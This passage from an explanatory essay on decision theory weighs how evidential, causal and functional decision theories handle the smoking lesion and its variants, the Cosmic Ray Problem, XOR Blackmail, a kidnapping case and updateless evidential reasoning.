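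Rationality may not require self-knowledge. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz points out that a decision theory only requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires. She could do that reliably without being able to say what they are, much as people walk without knowing which muscles they use.

Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire while making up her mind, as she became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz answers that this comes too late. Until she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, she has already decided, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined.

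Ahmed also gives an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT recommends refraining, you know that smoking is the worse news, and you know that this would be your reason for refraining. If you then refrain, you learn only that you respond to news the way an evidentialist does, which has no bearing on whether you have the lesion. So smoking wasn't the worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

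Schwarz constructs a case that he thinks escapes this argument. A gene causes cancer and also causes a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. You mildly enjoy smoking and very much want to avoid cancer. Since everyone with the gene smokes, refraining would be proof that you don't have it, so under EDT you should refrain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because you don't know whether smoking is the worse news by your own standards. If you had the gene, you would prefer smoking and cancer together to neither.

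Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, though he sees no difference from the original beyond the added details. The story requires a strange sort of ignorance, because the agent must be unable to tell a mild liking from an irresistible urge. But an agent that ignorant could surely still ask what to do, and she would gain nothing by refraining.

### Lesions that bypass desire

The tickle defense also depends on the lesion working through the craving. Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that acts later, by affecting whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Knowing her desires or her decision wouldn't help the agent then, so this lesion threatens ratification as well. Ahmed replies that in such a case the agent chooses whether to *try* to smoke. Trying isn't evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends it. Schwarz, who criticizes Ahmed elsewhere, thinks this is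 right.

A lesion that influences which decision theory people follow is more troublesome, but Eells and Ahmed both dismiss the idea. Eells argues that if we assume everyone is rational, we have already assumed that they use the correct rule, so the lesion can't change which rule they use. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT have the same implications for what those people should do, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by switching them from one theory to the other.

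Neal accepts Ahmed's argument for the case Ahmed has in mind, then describes a different case. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer. They also know that it doesn't cause cancer, because a randomized trial found no difference between people assigned to smoke and people assigned not to. Interviewers find that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires. The only explanation left for the correlation is that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule like CDT, under which they smoke. As for Eells's point, a person can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong, as one side of the Newcomb debate has for decades.

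Nobody in this story feels a revealing tickle, so Neal concludes that, under EDT, you apparently shouldn't smoke. He thinks you should smoke anyway. He asks whether you would try to avoid cancer by doing something foolish if you noticed that people whose decisions seem sensible to you get cancer more often than people whose decisions seem foolish.

Neal declines to guess how an evidentialist might respond, but one who already knows that she follows EDT has a natural answer. The lesion inclines people towards CDT, so following EDT is evidence that she doesn't have it, and she had that evidence long before anybody offered her a cigarette. Knowing her rule, as well as her beliefs and desires, can therefore keep smoking from being further evidence about the lesion, as knowing about the craving did before, so EDT lets her smoke. The answer fails if she isn't sure which rule she follows. Somebody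 who has read a lot of decision theory and keeps changing her mind might well treat her next choice as evidence about which rule she follows.

### A town of naive evidentialists

Yudkowsky and Soares raise an objection to their own example, in which Eve, a naive evidentialist, refrains from smoking because smoking is correlated with the lesion. They write that her probability distribution "lies to her". If everybody else also followed her theory, nobody would smoke, and there would be no such correlation. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide in some other way without knowing that they do, and be ignorant of her own desires.

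Suppose the town's inhabitants notice that the correlation has vanished and conclude that smoking is no longer a bad sign. The 260 cravers start smoking, and smoking becomes a sign of the lesion again, since 69% of smokers have it, compared with 3% of everyone else. If they keep deciding by the latest figures, they quit again. Whatever figures they act on, their behavior makes those figures inaccurate. Evidentialists who consult their own cravings don't have this problem, because they smoke if they have the craving, whatever the town's statistics are.

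They also do better, since the town's average utility is 794,260 if all the cravers smoke and 794,000 if nobody does. FDT agents who knew about their cravings would make the same choices and get the same average. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of average utility, FDT therefore has no advantage here over EDT with the tickle defense.

### How much of the case against EDT can rest on this?

Early in their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to distinguish FDT's success in Newcomb's problem from EDT's. The causalists' standard reply to such success is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this could explain why EDT does well, because EDT's irrationality is "independently attested by its poor performance in the smoking lesion problem". They think causalists can't dismiss FDT's success in the same way, because FDT has no such failure.

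In a footnote to the same section, however, they grant that an evidentialist who uses Eells's tickle defense or Jeffrey's ratification smokes, but add that the problem still reveals a fundamental weakness in EDT. Four sections later, after working through the case formally, they agree with Eells that it is contrived, because the agents have to choose without knowing their own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose. They say that they discuss it only because of its historical significance, and they advise philosophers to abandon it.

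These statements are compatible if "EDT" in the first one means naive EDT. But then the independent evidence counts only against naive EDT, and few evidentialists would defend a theory that requires you to ignore what you know about yourself. Someone who knows that she loves cigarettes can smoke without violating EDT.

Only Lewis's case, in which the agent can't tell what she wants, still counts against EDT, because she gives up a pleasure for nothing. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider that case unrealistic, so it gives their argument little support. They argue more generally that EDT goes wrong by treating every correlation between an act and the world as though it would persist however the agent chose. To support that claim against an evidentialist who knows what she wants, they need a problem in which she still gives something up for good news that she can't bring about. They offer several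 in place of the smoking lesion.

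## Does any version of the case tell functional from sophisticated evidential decision theory?

The original problem doesn't, provided the evidentialist can feel her own craving. Here is what five theories recommend in the smoking lesion and in Newcomb's problem:

| Theory | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive EDT | Refrain | One-box |
| CDT | Smoke | Two-box |
| Eells's EDT (metatickles) | Smoke | Two-box |
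| FDT | Smoke | One-box |
| EDT with the tickle defense for lesions but not predictors | Smoke | One-box |

The bottom row is Ahmed's position. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz reports that Ahmed accepts the tickle defense for the smoking lesion. But Ahmed takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, says Ahmed endorses the argument that one-boxers gain more on average. Eells thought an evidentialist should take both boxes, because the predictor goes by her beliefs and desires, and she already knows them. An evidentialist who disagrees with Eells can reply that the predictor foresees how her deliberation will end, which she can't learn in advance by examining her desires.

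FDT and Ahmed's EDT give the same advice in both problems, but FDT bases it on what depends on the agent's decision function, while Ahmed's EDT bases it on what her act is evidence for. One way to make them disagree is to find a problem in which, however well an agent knows herself, her act still gives her evidence about something that doesn't depend on her decision function.

### Robots that don't know what they like

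In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion problem (a "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument). The repaired version has to block the tickle defense without relying on false statistics about how evidentialists behave.

Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this, but none knows its own type. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, which don't include its utility function. Another part combines those beliefs with the utility function to work out what each act is worth, but the robot can't observe itself doing this, so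 there is no tickle for it to notice.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover:

- Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40
- Refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

It smokes. For EDT, Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random, so that neither act has probability zero. If smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking wouldn't be evidence of anything, and they would all prefer to smoke. If they all smoked on purpose, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of the hunter, and they would all prefer to refrain. They settle at smoking 1.5 times as often as the random rate, where the two acts are worth the same. Three-fifths of smokers are then smoke-lovers, so smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50, the same as refraining.

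If robots smoke at random 1% of the time, only 1.5% of smoke-lovers smoke. The rest give up 10 each, and the hunter destroys them anyway. More smoke-lovers smoke when nearly every robot is one, because refraining is then only weak evidence that a robot isn't. A commenter's formula implies that if 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of them smoke. Evidentialists can't blame these losses on false statistics, because the correlation comes from their own behavior.

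Demski says that updateless choice (choosing a whole policy as if before any observation) doesn't help, because the robots have no useful position of greater ignorance to choose from. An engineer who programmed both types could have the smoke-lovers smoke without adding any robots to the hunter's list. But a robot that chooses its own policy already has a utility function, and its choice is evidence about which one it has.

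Demski doesn't calculate FDT's verdict, but we can derive it in the same way as Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict on the lesion. If the robot isn't a smoke-lover, the other type's function controls its body and returns "refrain", which is worth 0:

- Smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45
- Refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

So FDT smokes, and the case separates it from an updateless EDT without self-knowledge, but not from a self-aware EDT, since a robot that knew its own type would smoke if it liked smoking. Ratification might also be enough to make EDT smoke. If a robot's beliefs distinguish deciding from acting, smoking is worth 10 more to a smoke-lover whichever decision it has made.

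Demski concedes that this is "simply a bad agent design", though perhaps not a bad model of how little people know about their own values. In the comments, Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs to use the same design against CDT. His robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, but then makes it so ill that it loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. Other robots value smoking at −100, and refraining is worth 0 to every robot. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover before it falls ill, so all smoke-lovers would do better to smoke.

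A smoke-lover that follows CDT values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, against 0 for refraining, so it refrains. One that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is coming and smoking is worth 10. It therefore smokes. Treutlein thinks the trouble is that both kinds of robot consider the possibility that they aren't smoke-lovers, but still use a smoke-lover's utilities to value what would happen to them in that case.

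In Treutlein's version, FDT's formula gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for smoking and 0 for refraining. So FDT recommends smoking in both versions, while CDT and EDT each recommend the wrong act in one of them.

It is debatable whether CDT goes wrong in Treutlein's version. Another commenter compares the case to a magic sword that helps good people do heroic deeds and curses evil people with lifelong itching. A good person who thinks most people are evil, and who can't tell which she is, should surely leave the sword alone. She could infer that she was good if she felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, but the example rules out this evidence. An FDT agent takes the sword because, if she is evil, a different function is moving her arm. This reasoning requires her to treat the good people's function as the one whose output she is choosing, without knowing that she is good, and it isn't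 obvious that she is entitled to do that. The question matters less in Demski's own version, because smoking is the better choice under CDT too.

### One dollar or a hundred

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to replace the lesion case with their Cosmic Ray Problem, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

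Suppose Eve, the evidentialist, is almost certain she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would be a strong sign of a cosmic ray and would leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1, just as she expected. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 because their choice has no effect on cosmic rays.

Eve's choice depends entirely on her prior belief about what she will do. If she expects to take the $100, then taking the $1 would suggest that a ray had struck her, so she takes the $100. The belief that leads her to take the $1 also has to be extreme. If a ray strikes one agent in a million, she takes the $1 only if she thinks the chance that she would choose the $100 without a ray is below about nine in a million.

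An evidentialist can also defend taking the $100. The ray works like van Fraassen's late-acting lesion, which comes between an intention and the act, and Ahmed's answer to van Fraassen applies here too. Eve chooses which sum to *try* to take. Trying to take the $100 isn't evidence of a ray, so under EDT she should try. The Cosmic Ray Problem therefore doesn't distinguish FDT from an evidentialist who thinks of her options as attempts, as long as she gives both some probability.

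### The termite letter

XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), is a harder case for EDT. "XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the wiki entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that the problem isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this. Should she pay?

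If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure that she does. So under EDT she pays. Knowing her own desires doesn't change this, because the link between paying and termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters rather than from a craving she could notice.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification doesn't help either, because she would still prefer to pay if she knew she was going to. Their argument depends on the predictor foreseeing her final act. If the predictor foresaw only her decision, then once she had decided to pay, the house would be free of termites whatever she did next, and keeping her money would look better. But then the letter would be false whenever she didn't carry out her decision, and by stipulation it is always true.

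An FDT agent refuses. What her function returns affects whether she gets the letter, but it doesn't affect the termites. Suppose one house in ten has them:

| Policy | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $100,000 |

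Payers lose $900 more on average than refusers and are just as likely to have termites. (Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* charges payers the $1,000 even when they have termites, which would raise their average loss to $101,000. But payers with termites never get a letter, so they never pay. Refusers lose less on average under either calculation.) Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so paying looks wise to anyone who counts only recipients.

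An updateless evidentialist chooses between the two rows of the table as if the letter had not yet arrived, so she doesn't count only recipients. Before it arrives, being someone who would pay is no evidence about termites, so she refuses, as Demski points out. XOR Blackmail therefore distinguishes FDT from a self-aware EDT that conditions on the letter, but not from updateless EDT.

An evidentialist might object that ignoring a letter in her hand goes against the spirit of EDT, which tells her to use everything she knows. She would have a point, because updateless choice changes the theory. But before the letter came, she would by her own standards have paid up to $900 to bind herself to refuse.

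### Paying for bad news

XOR Blackmail relies on an extraordinary predictor. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2024), Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case that does not require one.

John's kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will release him, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. He goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

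Imagine 200 prisoners in John's position, 100 for each side of the coin. If none of them pay, the tails prisoners see red 180 times in total and the heads prisoners 20 times, so 90% of red flashes go to tails prisoners, who will be tortured. If they all pay whenever they see red, the totals rise to 189 and 29, and the share falls to 86.7%. So John thinks torture is slightly less likely if he pays, and under EDT he pays. But the kidnappers torture 100 of the 200 prisoners either way. Paying only adds nine red flashes to each group, which lowers the share that tails prisoners see.

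Some philosophers would object to counting flashes. On their view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so his chance of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by adding a second coin flip to decide which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. They argue that all the major views then agree on 86.7% and 90%.

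The tickle defense doesn't work in this case. By paying, John learns that he also pays in the other round, and knowing his desires can't screen that off. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that ratification would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust it because it sometimes rules out every available act. Their target is in any case "classic" EDT. CDT and FDT agents both keep the dollar, since neither the act nor the function's output affects the coin.

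An updateless evidentialist also declines to pay, because before any light flashes, her chance of torture is one half under either policy, and paying costs money. So Isaacs and Levinstein's case separates FDT from the same kind of EDT as XOR Blackmail does. It is the cleaner objection because the only prediction it requires is John's prediction of himself.

### Self-aware and updateless

An evidentialist can be both self-aware and updateless. An updateless agent chooses her policy as if she had observed nothing, not even her own craving, but a policy maps observations to acts, and the craving can be one of those observations, as in "smoke if you feel the craving." If the lesion affects who has cravings but not which policy people choose, then adopting this policy is no evidence of the lesion, and cravers who follow it enjoy their cigarettes. So an evidentialist who chooses this way smokes,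 refuses to pay for the termite letter, and keeps the dollar in John's cell, just as an FDT agent would.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two theories side by side. Updateless EDT maximizes

E(V | decision rule),

and FDT maximizes

E(V | do(decision rule)),

where "do" covers logical as well as causal effects. They find that the theories agree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in Newcomb's problem, and in a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An ordinary evidentialist takes both boxes in the transparent version, however well she knows herself, because she can already see what they contain. She averages about $11,000, while somebody who takes only box B whenever she sees it full averages $990,010.

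MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless EDT seems to diverge from FDT only in problems whose coherence philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. They conclude that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT and is easier to use, because an agent can estimate its probabilities by observing similar agents, while nobody knows how to discover the logical dependencies that FDT requires. They have not proved this, and a proof would be hard without a formal theory of those dependencies. The boundary between the theories also isn't sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists hope for an "evidential version of FDT", which would condition on the function's output rather than intervene on it.

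The remaining candidate is Neal's version, in which the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule instead of giving them a craving. Neal thinks an FDT agent should smoke in this case, because it doesn't matter to her what other people with the same decision function do. He suggests philosophers concentrate on this problem because it is simpler than Newcomb's, and because anyone who disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem should say where the disagreement begins.

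An evidentialist does the same thing here whether or not she chooses updatelessly. She smokes if she knows that she follows EDT, but may refrain if she isn't sure, because her choice of policy could be evidence of the lesion. So even this case separates FDT from a self-aware, updateless EDT only if her self-awareness doesn't include knowing how she makes decisions.
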